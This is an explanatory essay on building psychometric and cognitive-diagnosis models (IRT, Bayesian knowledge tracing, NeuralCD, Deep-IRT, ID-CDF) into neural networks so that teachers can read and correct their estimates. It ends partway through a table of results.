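# Building psychometric, cognitive and clinical models into neural networks so that people can oversee them

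## What legibility means and which human-made models are borrowed

Some neural networks contain, or were trained under the guidance of, a model that people developed long before, such as a formula for scoring exams, a theory of how practice leads to mastery, a clinical questionnaire or a radiologist's list of signs. Researchers in education and medicine build these networks because a general-purpose network may predict well but use internal numbers that nobody can interpret. Borrowed structure gives some of those numbers a familiar meaning. A system is legible when it has internal quantities that an overseer can read in familiar terms. An overseer is the person responsible for checking or correcting the system's decisions, such as a teacher, a clinician or an auditor.

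A pupil answers a dozen fraction questions in a school mathematics tutoring system, and the teacher's dashboard labels the pupil "proficient". The teacher doubts this, having watched the same pupil add two fractions last week by adding the tops and then the bottoms. If the teacher accepts the label, the pupil moves on to decimals. If not, somebody has to overrule the system. Such labels are common, and *Logistic Knowledge Tracing Tutorial* (Pavlik, Eglington and colleagues, 2024) teaches developers to turn a model's numerical output into categories such as "needs work", "on track" and "proficient". Whether the teacher should believe the label depends on how the model calculates that number. The teacher's ability to correct it also depends on where the number sits in the calculation.

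### A network and its hidden state

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps. Each step multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to each sum. During training, a program compares the network's predictions with the right answers and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody assigns the weights a meaning, and after training they usually have none that a person can identify.

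Knowledge tracing is the task of predicting a learner's next answers from the answers so far. Piech, Bassen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing*, gave this task to a recurrent network, one that carries a list of numbers forward from each answer to the next. That list is the hidden state. Two lines describe the simplest version of deep knowledge tracing (DKT):

h_t = tanh(W_hx x_t + W_hh h_{t−1} + b_h)

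y_t = σ(W_yh h_t + b_y)

Here x_t encodes the latest exercise and whether the pupil got it right. The hidden state h_t combines x_t with the previous state, and tanh keeps each entry between −1 and 1. The output y_t holds one probability for each exercise in the collection. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Piech and colleagues' DKT represents the pupil with the doubtful fractions as a hidden state of 200 numbers, none of which stands for fractions specifically. According to *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021), nobody can determine a student's level of mastery explicitly from that state. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) describes a workaround, which is to average the predicted probabilities for all the items a student answered in one skill and use the result as a stand-in for knowledge. This gives the teacher a figure, but the figure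 has the same oddities as DKT's predictions. In the original version, the estimated chance of success occasionally fell after a right answer and rose after a wrong one.

Researchers usually score such predictions by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that a pupil answered correctly than to one that a pupil got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On data from ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor, Piech and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.86 for DKT, against 0.69 for the best earlier result. That figure was inflated because the data file repeated an interaction once for every skill attached to it, each copy with the same right-or-wrong mark, so a model could see an answer in one row and then "predict" it in the next. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge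 Tracing*, count 283,105 distinct interactions among 459,208 tagged rows, and they credit Xiong and colleagues with showing that DKT's AUC drops to between 0.73 and 0.75 once the copies are removed. Even when calculated without duplicates, AUC does not measure legibility, because two models can rank answers equally well while a teacher can follow only one of them.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

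An explanation is faithful when it reflects what produced the output. It is plausible when it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing the two, and gave a simple example of how they can differ. Suppose developers add a second component that writes explanations, and train it on explanations written by people. It will learn to write convincing explanations, but nothing in that training makes them reflect the calculation in the first component. On the teacher's dashboard, such a component might produce "proficient, because the last four answers on common denominators were correct". The four answers may be real and the explanation sensible, even though the network's output depended mostly on the student's good results in geometry.

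In their example, a judge reads a prediction of reoffending and takes the explanation beside it for the system's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" there. The same danger applies in the classroom, because people are more likely to check a clumsy explanation than a plausible one.

Asking people whether an explanation seems good measures only its plausibility, not whether it reflects how the system reached its output. Better decisions by users don't establish this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random content words whenever its output is right and random punctuation marks whenever its output is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would look silly and make them distrust the output, but the highlights have no connection with how the system produced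 it.

Forward simulation tests an explanation by showing people the input and the explanation, hiding the model's output, and asking them to predict it. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, favour this test because participants can succeed only if the explanation matches the model. They caution that if the model is simple enough, participants can succeed by applying its parameters mechanically, without knowing what the model is for. They also cite a systematic review of explainable models of student performance that found no studies evaluating their own explanations.

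Pinto and Paquette hold that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible, and that it must be plausible to be intelligible. The plausibility requirement seems too strong for an overseer. Their example of an implausible explanation is that a model predicts a student is disengaged because the student did well on a problem. If that explanation is faithful, it exposes a fault in the model, as they point out, which makes it very useful to an auditor looking for faults.

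Surveys of the field, such as *A Survey of Explainable Knowledge Tracing* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), divide models into transparent ones and black boxes that need explaining afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that both kinds need to be tested for faithfulness, because "inherently interpretable" is a claim, and a designer who makes it must run the same tests as everyone else. This is easy to overlook in networks with borrowed structure. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend judging faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no, since an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere.

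### The models that designers borrow

**Item response theory** (IRT) comes from educational testing, where, as Yeung (2019), in *Deep-IRT*, recounts, it has been in use since the 1950s. The one-parameter version gives each person one number, ability θ, and each question one number, difficulty b:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

When a pupil's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 when ability is one unit above the difficulty and falls to 0.27 when ability is one unit below. The chance depends only on this gap, so the order of the questions from easy to hard is the same for every pupil. A teacher can dispute these claims, for example by saying that question 7 is not that hard but is badly worded. The formula treats ability as fixed, which is reasonable for a one-hour exam but not for a term of lessons meant to change it.

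**Bayesian knowledge tracing** (BKT), which Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, introduced, puts the change at the centre. A pupil either has mastered a skill or has not, and the model keeps p, the probability of mastery. It needs four parameters:

- the prior, which is p before the first answer;
- the learning rate t, the chance that a pupil without the skill acquires it at a practice opportunity;
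- the guess rate g, the chance of a right answer without mastery;
- the slip rate s, the chance of a wrong answer despite mastery.

After each answer the model first revises p in the light of the evidence, by Bayes' rule, and then allows for learning:

after a right answer, q = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

after a wrong answer, q = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

then new p = q + t(1 − q)

Suppose the fractions pupil starts at p = 0.4, with slip 0.1, guess 0.2 and learning rate 0.1, and answers correctly. A pupil who has mastered the skill answers correctly with probability 0.9, which contributes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A pupil who hasn't mastered it guesses correctly with probability 0.2, which contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. So q = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.25, which makes the new p 0.775. If the answer had been wrong, q would have fallen to 0.077 and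 p to 0.169.

Two more right answers raise p from 0.775 to 0.945 and then to 0.989. Teachers do something similar without a computer. Maier, Baker and Stalzer (2021) observed in *Challenges to Applying Performance Factor Analysis to Existing Learning Systems* that most commercial adaptive systems at that time used either BKT or a simpler rule, such as three right answers in a row.

A reader can also check a formula this short by hand. *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen, 2025) gives the learning step as q + tq. With the numbers above, that yields 0.825, but starting from q = 0.95 it yields 1.045, which is too high to be a probability. The paper's wrong-answer formula also has a stray guess term in the numerator. These are probably misprints, because a later formula in the paper has the wrong-answer fraction right.

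A parameter with a familiar name may not behave as the name suggests, though. In *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, van de Sande (2013) showed that guess and slip must add up to less than 1, because above that limit a right answer counts against mastery. Van de Sande also explained why fitting BKT only to a class's average success rate at each practice step leaves some parameters undetermined. A change in the guess rate can offset a change in the prior (the share of pupils who arrive with the skill). When slip is 0.1, a prior of 0.4 with a guess rate of 0.2 yields exactly the same class curve as a prior of 0.16 with a guess rate of 0.4, so the prior is not identifiable from that curve. Van de Sande found that the ambiguity disappears when the model follows individual pupils' sequences containing both right and wrong answers.

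**Performance factors analysis** (PFA), from Pavlik, Cen and Koedinger (2009), in *Performance factors analysis*, drops the idea of a hidden switch and counts. For every skill k that a question requires, it takes the pupil's number of past right answers r_k and wrong answers w_k:

P(correct) = σ(Σ_k (β_k + γ_k r_k + ρ_k w_k))

β sets the starting level for a skill, γ is the weight of each success and ρ the weight of each failure. With invented values β = −0.5, γ = 0.3 and ρ = −0.1, four right answers and two wrong ones on a single skill give −0.5 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is 0.62. Because the skills add up, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Pavlik and colleagues treat IRT and PFA as members of one family, in which a sum of separate contributions goes through the same curve.

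Maier and colleagues fitted PFA to a sixth-grade mathematics course with 64 skills. For six skills, γ was negative, so each right answer lowered the forecast. For seven others, γ and ρ were both zero, so the pupil's answers did not change the forecast. All of these skills had little data. The problem did not show in the AUC, which was 0.83 on questions that involved only rare skills and 0.78 on the test data as a whole. It could be found and fixed only because the parameters had meanings, which made some values recognisably wrong. When Maier and colleagues made all the rare skills share one set of parameters, the nonsensical values disappeared and overall accuracy did not fall.

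### Where the borrowed structure sits

According to *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021), human knowledge can enter a learning system through the training data, the architecture, the loss function (the error score that training reduces) or a check on the finished output. For an overseer who wants to correct a decision, it is more useful to know how the readable quantity relates to the prediction. The network may compute its prediction from that quantity, or it may compute the quantity separately and not use it for the prediction. The quantity may also have shaped the training but be absent from the finished network.

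*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that turns an input x into a set of human-named concepts c, then computes the prediction y from c alone. Given a knee x-ray, for example, the network estimates concepts such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and grades the arthritis from those estimates. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, they can correct that value and the last part of the network recomputes the grade. Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) works this way without a neural network. It forecasts the chance that a student's next answer is correct as p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g, where p is the probability that the student knows the skill, s is the probability of a slip and g is the probability of a correct guess. At p = 0.775 the forecast is 0.74. If the teacher remembers last week's mistake and sets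 p to 0.3, the forecast falls to 0.41. Yeung's Deep-IRT uses item response theory (IRT) in the same way, with a network that estimates the student's ability θ and the item's difficulty b, from which IRT computes the prediction.

A side read-out looks the same on a dashboard and behaves differently. Girard, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *RegKT*, keep the two lines of DKT and add a third:

v_t = W_v h_t + b_v

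Training pushes the final v towards the ability score that a separately fitted IRT model gives the same student, so a teacher can read v as an estimate of ability. But the line that computes y is unchanged and does not include v. If the teacher changes v from 1.5 to −0.5, every predicted probability stays the same. Koh and colleagues make the general point that editing c at the time of use does not change y in networks of the form c ← x → y, which predict the concepts c and the outcome y from a shared input x.

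The system could work backwards from the teacher's corrected v to a hidden state only by choosing one arbitrarily. The hidden state contains two hundred numbers, and infinitely many hidden states share v = −0.5 but give different forecasts. Even in the two-number hidden state that Girard and colleagues used for a small data set on fractions, v leaves one direction undetermined.

The score v still has some value because it is computed from the same hidden state as the prediction y, and training on v reshapes that state, so the two will often move together. The score accurately gives the hidden state's position along one direction, so Girard and colleagues are partly right to argue that a score taken from the model's own internals is more faithful than explanations produced afterwards by a separate method. But how much the predictions depend on that direction, if at all, is determined by the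 trained weights and has to be measured.

Structure can also be present only in the training signal. Girard and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to penalise DKT during training whenever the skills it learns fail to follow sensible learning curves. The resulting network might well behave more reasonably, but its hidden state would still be unnamed, and a teacher would have nothing to edit. The categories are not strict, and RegKT fits two of them, because the penalty that gives v its meaning also changes the weights that produce y.

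Editing a readable quantity can change the output only if the last step of the calculation takes that quantity as input. The last step then determines how the output responds, which may not be what the overseer intends. Koh and colleagues describe networks that predict the output y from both the concepts c and the original input x. An edit to c reaches the output, but the original input also reaches it through a side channel, so the overseer cannot change one concept in isolation. Even without this second route, a concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem known as leakage.

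An edit also changes only the model. Koh and colleagues imagine that swelling accompanies severe arthritis but doesn't cause it. Correcting the model's estimate of swelling could then make its grade for a patient more accurate, but reducing the swelling itself would not change the arthritis.

### Describing the pupil and describing the network

A tutoring system's dashboard can make legible both a statement about the pupil, such as "This pupil has probably mastered fractions", and a statement about the system, such as "The system moved on to decimals because its mastery estimate passed the threshold". Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The teacher can check the first statement by giving the pupil a sheet of fractions problems. Checking the second requires changing the estimate and seeing whether the system still moves on.

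A model can give a faithful account of how the system makes its predictions without describing the pupil accurately, and the reverse is also possible. A Bayesian knowledge tracing model with a badly chosen guess rate may put mastery at 0.95 for a pupil who is mostly guessing. The account of the system is then faithful, but the description of the pupil is wrong. Conversely, a side read-out may closely match the pupil's real ability while the predictions depend on other parts of the hidden state. Old and respected formulas don't guarantee accurate descriptions either. Khalid and colleagues report a finding by Scruggs and colleagues that, in a learning game, a very simple baseline predicted scores on a later test better than the ability estimates of most knowledge-tracing models did.

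"Interpretable" has both meanings in this literature, which causes much confusion. Khalid and colleagues call a knowledge-tracing model interpretable if it provides an explicit ability estimate for each skill and each student at each step. This requirement concerns describing students, and a developer could meet it by attaching one side read-out per skill to DKT without changing any predictions. *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021) addresses the other meaning, stating that the recurrent architecture is well understood but that it remains difficult to understand how the model adapts its weights to a given prediction task.

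In plain BKT the distinction hardly matters, because p both describes the pupil and is the only information about the pupil that the model carries forward. It matters much more when a system explains its predictions in fluent prose. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents ReasonKT, a knowledge-tracing system that writes a chain of reasoning about the pupil. The work calls these traces "inspectable" but does not call them automatically faithful. A developer can use them to find errors and to see which evidence the system appears to draw on. A teacher who reads "the pupil confuses numerators with denominators" has learned something worth checking about the pupil, but does not yet know whether that sentence influenced the prediction.

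## Item response and skill-diagnosis layers on a neural network

In Yeung's Deep-IRT, unlike in RegKT, the forecast depends entirely on two readable scores. They are called "ability" and "difficulty", but whether those names are accurate depends on what the network feeds into each score.

### From memory to forecast in Deep-IRT

The underlying network is Zhang and colleagues' dynamic key-value memory network (DKVMN), which keeps two tables. The key table M^k has one row for each hidden topic and is the same for every pupil. The value table M^v holds the pupil's current state on each topic and changes after every answer. The network learns the topics during training, and nobody names them.

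When a question comes up, Deep-IRT goes through six steps:

1. It looks up k_t, a list of numbers describing the question, and compares it with each row of the key table: w_i = softmax(M^k_i · k_t). The resulting weights are positive and add up to 1. A question on adding fractions might put 0.7 on one topic and 0.3 on another.
2. It averages the pupil's states with those weights: r_t = Σ_i w_i M^v_i.
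3. It joins r_t to k_t and computes a feature vector: f_t = tanh(W_f [r_t, k_t] + b_f).
4. The ability network turns the feature vector into one number: θ = tanh(W_θ f_t + b_θ).
5. The difficulty network does the same with the question's description alone: β = tanh(W_β k_t + b_β).
6. The item response formula gives the forecast: p = σ(3θ − β).

Plain DKVMN skips steps 4 to 6 and computes p directly from f_t. The factor of 3 is a practical fix for a cap on the forecast. Tanh keeps θ and β between −1 and 1, so without the factor the forecast could not exceed σ(2), or 0.88.

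After the pupil answers, the network looks up a second list of numbers, specific to that question and whether the answer was right or wrong. From this list it computes what to erase (e_t) and what to add (a_t), then updates each row of the pupil's table in proportion to the row's weight w_i. Row M^v_i becomes M^v_i ∘ (1 − w_i e_t) + w_i a_t, where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry.

Yeung trained both models five times on each of five data sets. On ASSIST2009, Deep-IRT's average AUC was 0.8165 against 0.8161 for DKVMN, and on ASSIST2015 it was 0.7288 against 0.7294. The largest gap on any data set was 0.003. None of the AUC differences was statistically significant, though Yeung notes that this does not prove the two perform equally. Yeung also tuned the size of each network separately, so the item response layer was not the only difference between them. On ASSIST2009 Deep-IRT had 67,602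 parameters and DKVMN 27,801, while on a simulated data set Deep-IRT was much smaller than DKVMN. Still, the gaps are small and go in both directions, so the item response layer probably reduces accuracy very little.

Judging by the equations, this is probably because θ can carry nearly everything that DKVMN's output carried. The ability network computes θ from f_t, the same vector from which DKVMN makes its whole forecast. The layer therefore hardly restricts the network and guarantees little about what the two numbers mean.

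### What Deep-IRT's ability and difficulty scores mean

Suppose Deep-IRT estimates a pupil's ability on a fractions question as θ = 0.5 and the question's difficulty as β = 0.2. The forecast probability of a correct answer is σ(3θ − β) = σ(1.5 − 0.2) = σ(1.3), or 0.79. Setting θ = 0.3 and β = −0.4 gives the same forecast, because 0.9 + 0.4 is also 1.3. A teacher would read the first pair as a fairly able pupil facing a slightly hard question, and the second as a weaker pupil facing an easy one. Training on the pupil's answer can't distinguish the two pairs, because the error depends only on the forecast and that answer.

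Classical IRT has a milder version of this problem. Adding 1 to every pupil's ability and to every question's difficulty changes no forecast, so testers fix the scale by convention, for example by setting the average ability to 0. One convention is enough because a pupil's θ is the same for every question. In Deep-IRT, θ can vary by question because the ability network receives the question's description k_t. The network can raise every pupil's θ by 0.2 on one question while the difficulty network raises that question's β by 0.6, which leaves the forecasts unchanged. Each question therefore has its own free adjustment. The tanh functions limit its size, and a small network may not manage every adjustment exactly, but nothing in training favours the adjustment that would make β a good measure of difficulty.

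The factor of 3 makes it likely that the ability score, θ, will contain part of the question's difficulty, which is a form of leakage. β can shift the input of σ by at most 1 in either direction, so for a pupil with θ = 0 it can move the predicted probability of a correct answer only between 0.27 and 0.73. If similar pupils answer some questions correctly 90 per cent of the time and others 10 per cent of the time, θ has to account for the rest of the difference.

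Comparisons on a single question are still valid. Two pupils who face the same question share its β, so the difference between their θs follows from the difference between their forecasts. A teacher could reasonably use Deep-IRT to compare pupils on one question, or to follow one pupil's progress on it. But a pupil with θ = 0.5 on a fractions question and θ = 0.3 on a decimals question is not necessarily better at fractions.

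Yeung checked Deep-IRT's difficulty scores for 131 questions from a Hong Kong mathematics app. The scores had a correlation of 0.56 with the share of students who failed each question on their first attempt, compared with 0.96 for scores from a plain IRT model. The publisher's ratings of each question as easy, medium or hard had a correlation of 0.40 with the failure share, 0.39 with the plain IRT scores and only 0.08 with the Deep-IRT scores.

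Yeung takes the low figure as a reason to examine whether Deep-IRT's difficulties are more accurate than the traditional ones. They could be, since Deep-IRT uses every attempt and allows for what the pupil had learned by then, and three crude ratings are a weak standard. But it would be odd for a better measure of difficulty to have almost no correlation with the publisher's judgement when simpler measures do correlate with it. It seems more likely that difficulty is leaking into θ, although these correlations can't confirm it.

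Yeung also followed one randomly chosen ASSIST2009 student through 50 answers. After a wrong answer on equations with more than two steps, the student's estimated ability on them and the forecast both rose. Right answers on shorter equations lowered both. The trade-off between θ and β does not explain this, because a skill's β stays constant over time. The problem comes from the memory update, where the network is as free to learn what to erase and add after a wrong answer as after a right one. The weights that turn memory into θ can also be positive or negative, so nothing in the equations forces θ down after a wrong answer. BKT can also raise its estimate after a wrong answer when mastery is very low, but only through its learning step, where a teacher can see the cause.

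A teacher can change Deep-IRT's forecast by correcting θ, but the correction lasts for only that forecast. If the teacher changes θ from 0.5 to −0.2 on the question with β = 0.2, the forecast drops from 0.79 to 0.31. The network never writes θ back into the pupil's memory table, so at the next question it computes a new θ from the old memory. In BKT, a corrected probability of mastery carries forward. To get the same effect in Deep-IRT, somebody would have to edit the value table, whose entries have no names.

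### NeuralCD and the expert table

*Neural Cognitive Diagnosis for Intelligent Education Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced NeuralCD, a design in which a pupil's scores do not depend on the question. NeuralCD is a form of cognitive diagnosis, which estimates from test answers which skills a person has. Unlike knowledge tracing, cognitive diagnosis usually treats those skills as fixed while the person answers. Its classical model is DINA, which treats each skill as either mastered or not. DINA assumes that a pupil who has every skill a question requires will answer correctly unless they slip, and that a pupil who lacks any of those skills can only guess.

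NeuralCD starts from the same expert table as DINA, known as the Q-matrix. It has a row for each question and a column for each skill, with a 1 where the question needs the skill and a 0 elsewhere. The row for "1/2 + 1/3" might have a 1 under "adding fractions" and "common denominators" and a 0 under everything else. The network then learns three things: a proficiency between 0 and 1 for each pupil on each skill (h^s), a difficulty between 0 and 1 for each question on each skill (h^diff), and a single number per question for how sharply it separates strong pupils from weak ones (h^disc). It combines them as

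x = Q_e ∘ (h^s − h^diff) × h^disc

where Q_e is the question's row in the table. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a student has a proficiency of 0.60 on ordering fractions and meets a question with a difficulty of 0.35 on that skill. The gap is 0.25, and with an invented discrimination of 0.8 the entry in x is 0.2. Skills that the question does not need contribute 0. Three further layers, of 512, 256 and 1 units, turn x into the probability of a right answer.

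Those layers could undo the meaning of the scores, so Wang and colleagues allow only positive weights in them. Each layer also applies an increasing function, so if any required skill goes up while everything else stays the same, the forecast must go up too. Educational measurement had long assumed this property, called monotonicity.

Only the table ties each position in h^s to a particular skill, such as fractions rather than decimals, and the constraint ensures that a higher number means greater proficiency. When a pupil answers a fractions question correctly, training can change only the proficiencies that have a 1 in the question's row, and it can only raise them. Without the constraint, a network could give weak pupils high numbers, compensate with negative weights, and make exactly the same forecasts.

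A pupil's proficiency on a skill in NeuralCD is also one number for all questions, so it can't absorb a single question's difficulty as Deep-IRT's θ can. But adding 0.1 to every pupil's proficiency on ordering fractions, and 0.1 to every question's difficulty on it, still leaves the gaps between proficiency and difficulty unchanged, as long as the numbers stay between 0 and 1. The student's 0.60 could just as well be 0.70 with a difficulty of 0.45. In a later article, *NeuralCD*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore advise reading proficiencies together with the estimated difficulties, and warn that scores from separately trained models are not strictly comparable. A school that sets a pass mark of 0.6 would need to set it again whenever the developer retrains the model.

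NeuralCD improved predictions modestly. On examination data from a Chinese learning platform, it reached an AUC of 0.820, against 0.813 for the best older model and 0.686 for DINA. On ASSISTments data without the duplicated rows, it reached 0.749, against 0.732 for the best older model and 0.676 for DINA.

How much a proficiency score means depends on how many answers it is based on. In the examination data, students answered an average of only 2.28 questions on each skill they encountered. Many skills never came up. Wang and colleagues plotted one ASSISTments student's scores on 123 skills, of which the training answers covered 45. The other 78 scores stayed close to their starting value of 0.5 because no answers changed them. On a dashboard, these scores would look the same as the score of a student who had answered ten questions and got half right. KaNCD, an extension of NeuralCD, fills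 these gaps by learning how skills are associated. On a harder ASSISTments test, where most questions involved skills that the student's training answers barely covered, KaNCD reached an AUC of 0.732, while NeuralCD fell to 0.633. Teachers should still know that KaNCD infers these scores from other skills.

The expert table can also be wrong. In the examination data, experts had tagged a question about parallel and perpendicular planes with a single skill, "Number and formula". NeuralCD would lower a pupil's "Number and formula" score after a wrong answer to this question, and a teacher would assign the wrong exercises. Wang and colleagues trained a text model to propose more skills from the question's wording. It suggested several sensible geometry skills for this question, and overall AUC rose from 0.820 to 0.835. But it always proposed 20 skills per question, some of them irrelevant, and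 gave those it proposed for this question nearly identical weights. *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (2026) keeps people involved in revising the table and uses NeuralCD to evaluate the result. Even a correct table lists only skills, so if a pupil adds fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators, the model reports a low score on adding fractions but doesn't identify the misconception.

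### Measuring whether scores agree with answers

Nobody can observe a pupil's true proficiency, so Wang and colleagues tested the scores with a measure called the degree of agreement. For each skill, they compared every pair of pupils with different scores, using the questions on that skill that both pupils answered but only one got right. They calculated how often the pupil with the higher score was the one who got the question right, then averaged the results over pairs and then over skills.

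Suppose Ana scores 0.8 on fractions and Ben 0.5, and both answered the same ten fraction questions. They had the same result on six. Of the other four, Ana alone was right on three and Ben alone on one, so the agreement between their scores and their answers is 3/4, or 0.75. Random scores should give about 0.5.

In the 2019 article, NeuralCD had much higher agreement than DINA, whose agreement was barely above that of random scores. The 2023 article corrected a mistake in the formula, and DINA then had the highest agreement on both data sets. NeuralCD was still well above random, and its agreement dropped noticeably when Wang and colleagues removed either the expert table or the positive-weight constraint. The ablations therefore support the design, but the corrected results do not support the claim that NeuralCD's scores fit the answers better than a classical model's.

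Wang and colleagues attribute DINA's lead to the measure's close match with the intuition behind DINA, and they note that DINA predicts poorly. DINA's yes-or-no mastery values may also contribute. The measure skips pairs of pupils with equal mastery values, so it may test DINA only on pupils it rates as clearly different, while also testing NeuralCD on pupils it rates 0.61 and 0.60.

DINA had the highest agreement in the comparison but the lowest AUC. Agreement is a fairly undemanding test. If two pupils answered the same fraction questions, the one who got more right must also be ahead on the questions where they differ, so a plain percentage of right answers would do well. Agreement depends only on the order of pupils, so it doesn't show whether a score of 0.6 is enough to move on to decimals. It also treats every skill in a question's row as equally responsible for the answer. A high value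 is good evidence that the scores aren't reversed or shuffled, which is roughly what the table and the constraint are there to prevent.

### Pupils with the same answers and different scores

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability and Explainability for Personalized Learner Modeling*, found that NeuralCD can give different scores to students with identical answers, a problem that agreement does not detect. They compared the scores of such students in a data set of 4,209 high-school students who each answered 20 questions. More than half of the distances between these students' scores were above zero, though that count includes even tiny differences. NeuralCD gives each student a random starting score and then adjusts it in many small steps, in random order, until the forecasts fit. Two students with the same answers can therefore end up with different scores that predict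 equally well. A teacher would be unable to explain to two such students why one of them scored lower.

Their second complaint is what they call explainability overfitting, in which scores agree better with the answers used in training than with answers held back for testing. Li and colleagues measure this by reversing the degree of agreement. When one student got a question right and another got it wrong, they count how often the first student has the higher score on the skills the question requires. If this consistency is 0.8 on the training answers and 0.6 on the held-back ones, the rate of overfitting is 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 0.25. Overfitting is unsurprising, because NeuralCD fits 123 skill scores to every student, and students in their ASSISTments data gave only about 78 answers each.

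The remedy, a framework called ID-CDF, no longer stores adjustable scores for each student. It writes the student's answers as a list, with 1 for right, −1 for wrong and 0 for unanswered, and passes the list through a network that all students share:

f = σ(W_1 x + b_1)

θ = σ(W_2 f + b_2)

Here θ is the full list of skill scores, and W_1 and W_2 contain only positive weights, so an additional right answer cannot lower a score. A second network computes question features from everyone's answers, and a third predicts each answer from the skill scores and question features.

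Identical answers now always produce identical scores. Li and colleagues tested this by copying every student and comparing the scores of original and copy. Their identifiability measure averages 1/(1 + d)², where d is the distance between the two sets of scores, and it was 1.000 on all four data sets. None of the earlier models they compared reached 1. Starting all of NeuralCD's scores from the same constant helped but did not solve the problem.

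The perfect score of 1.000 follows from the design, though. A function that gave every student 0.5 on every skill would also score 1.000. Li and colleagues also use "identifiable" in a narrower sense than a statistician would. ID-CDF ensures that one trained model gives the same scores to students with the same answers, but not that the data permit only one set of scores. If the model were trained again, two such students would still match each other, but their scores might differ from those in the first run. The narrower property is valuable for fairness between students, but it is not enough for deciding whether 0.6 means mastery.

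The consistency results are more informative because the design does not guarantee them. ID-CDF's scores were more consistent with students' answers than those of the earlier models, and the gap between training and held-back answers was much smaller. Consistency fell sharply when Li and colleagues removed the positive-weight condition. ID-CDF also predicted answers better than the earlier models in most comparisons.

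ID-CDF makes it easier to check how a single question affects the scores. If a teacher believes that question 7 was badly worded, the teacher can set every answer to it to 0 and see how each score changes, with no retraining. But the method makes it harder to check which skill a score reflects. The two equations above do not use the expert table, and all their weights are positive, so a right answer in geometry also raises the fractions score, by an amount that training determines. General ability may justify some of that rise, but a teacher who sees the fractions score go up cannot assume that the pupil did any fractions. Li and colleagues describe the positive-weight constraint only for the step from answers to scores, not for the step from scores to forecasts, so a teacher who raises a score by hand has no guarantee that the forecast will rise.

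Statisticians study when answers could determine pupils' skills, given unlimited data, and this depends heavily on the test's design. "Pure" questions, which require only one skill, are central to *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (2026). If "adding fractions" and "common denominators" appear only in questions that need both, a wrong answer can't show which skill is missing, and a network can attribute the error to either one without changing its predictions. The paper also assumes that pupils with the skill answer a pure question correctly strictly more often than pupils without it. NeuralCD's later versions require only that weights not be negative, which allows a weight of zero. The skill would then have a name and a score but no effect on predictions.

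### New questions and new kinds of test-taker

NeuralCD learns a separate set of difficulty numbers for each question, so it cannot be used on a question that nobody has answered yet. Two newer designs also use the question's text. *Beyond ID Embeddings* (2026) makes a first estimate of what a question demands from its text, then calibrates that estimate with students' answers. *SkillEval* (2026) applies NeuralCD's formula to language models instead of pupils to estimate each model's mastery of separate skills. A small network computes each question's difficulty and discrimination from its text, so SkillEval can predict how a model will do on new questions. It keeps the part of the formula that describes the pupil and the constraint that greater mastery cannot lower the predicted performance.

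Personality tests need a different constraint because they have no right answers. In a forced-choice test, a person ranks several statements by how well they fit. *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (2025) redefines monotonicity: the stronger a person's trait, the more likely they are to rank its statement higher. It adapts the degree of agreement in the same way. One neural model in its comparison did better than random on that measure but worse than the other neural models, so a neural network doesn't automatically produce scores in the right order here.

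*Beyond Scores* (2026) describes an assessment tool for trainee teachers that runs on NeuralCD and adds visualised chains of reasoning.

### Replacing NeuralCD's hidden layers with curves

A teacher can see the direction of a skill's effect from positive weights, but 512 hidden units still make its size and shape hard to see. To fix this, Yang, Qin and colleagues proposed KAN2CD in *Endowing Interpretability for Neural Cognitive Diagnosis by Efficient Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025). In an ordinary layer, each connection has one weight, and each unit applies a fixed nonlinear function to its weighted sum. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), each connection has its own learned curve, and the layer adds up the curves' outputs. With a single layer, the forecast is a sum of one curve per skill, and a person can plot and inspect each curve.

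KAN2CD comes in two main forms. One keeps NeuralCD's formula for x and replaces only the layers that follow with a KAN. The other, KAN2CD-e, builds nearly the whole model from KANs. Yang and colleagues compared AUC on four education data sets:

| Data set | NeuralCD | NeuralCD with KAN layers | KAN2CD-e |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 0.748 | 0.757 | 0.766 |
| SLP | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.861 |
| JunYi | 0.807 | 0.804 | 0.832 |
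| FrcSub | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.913 |

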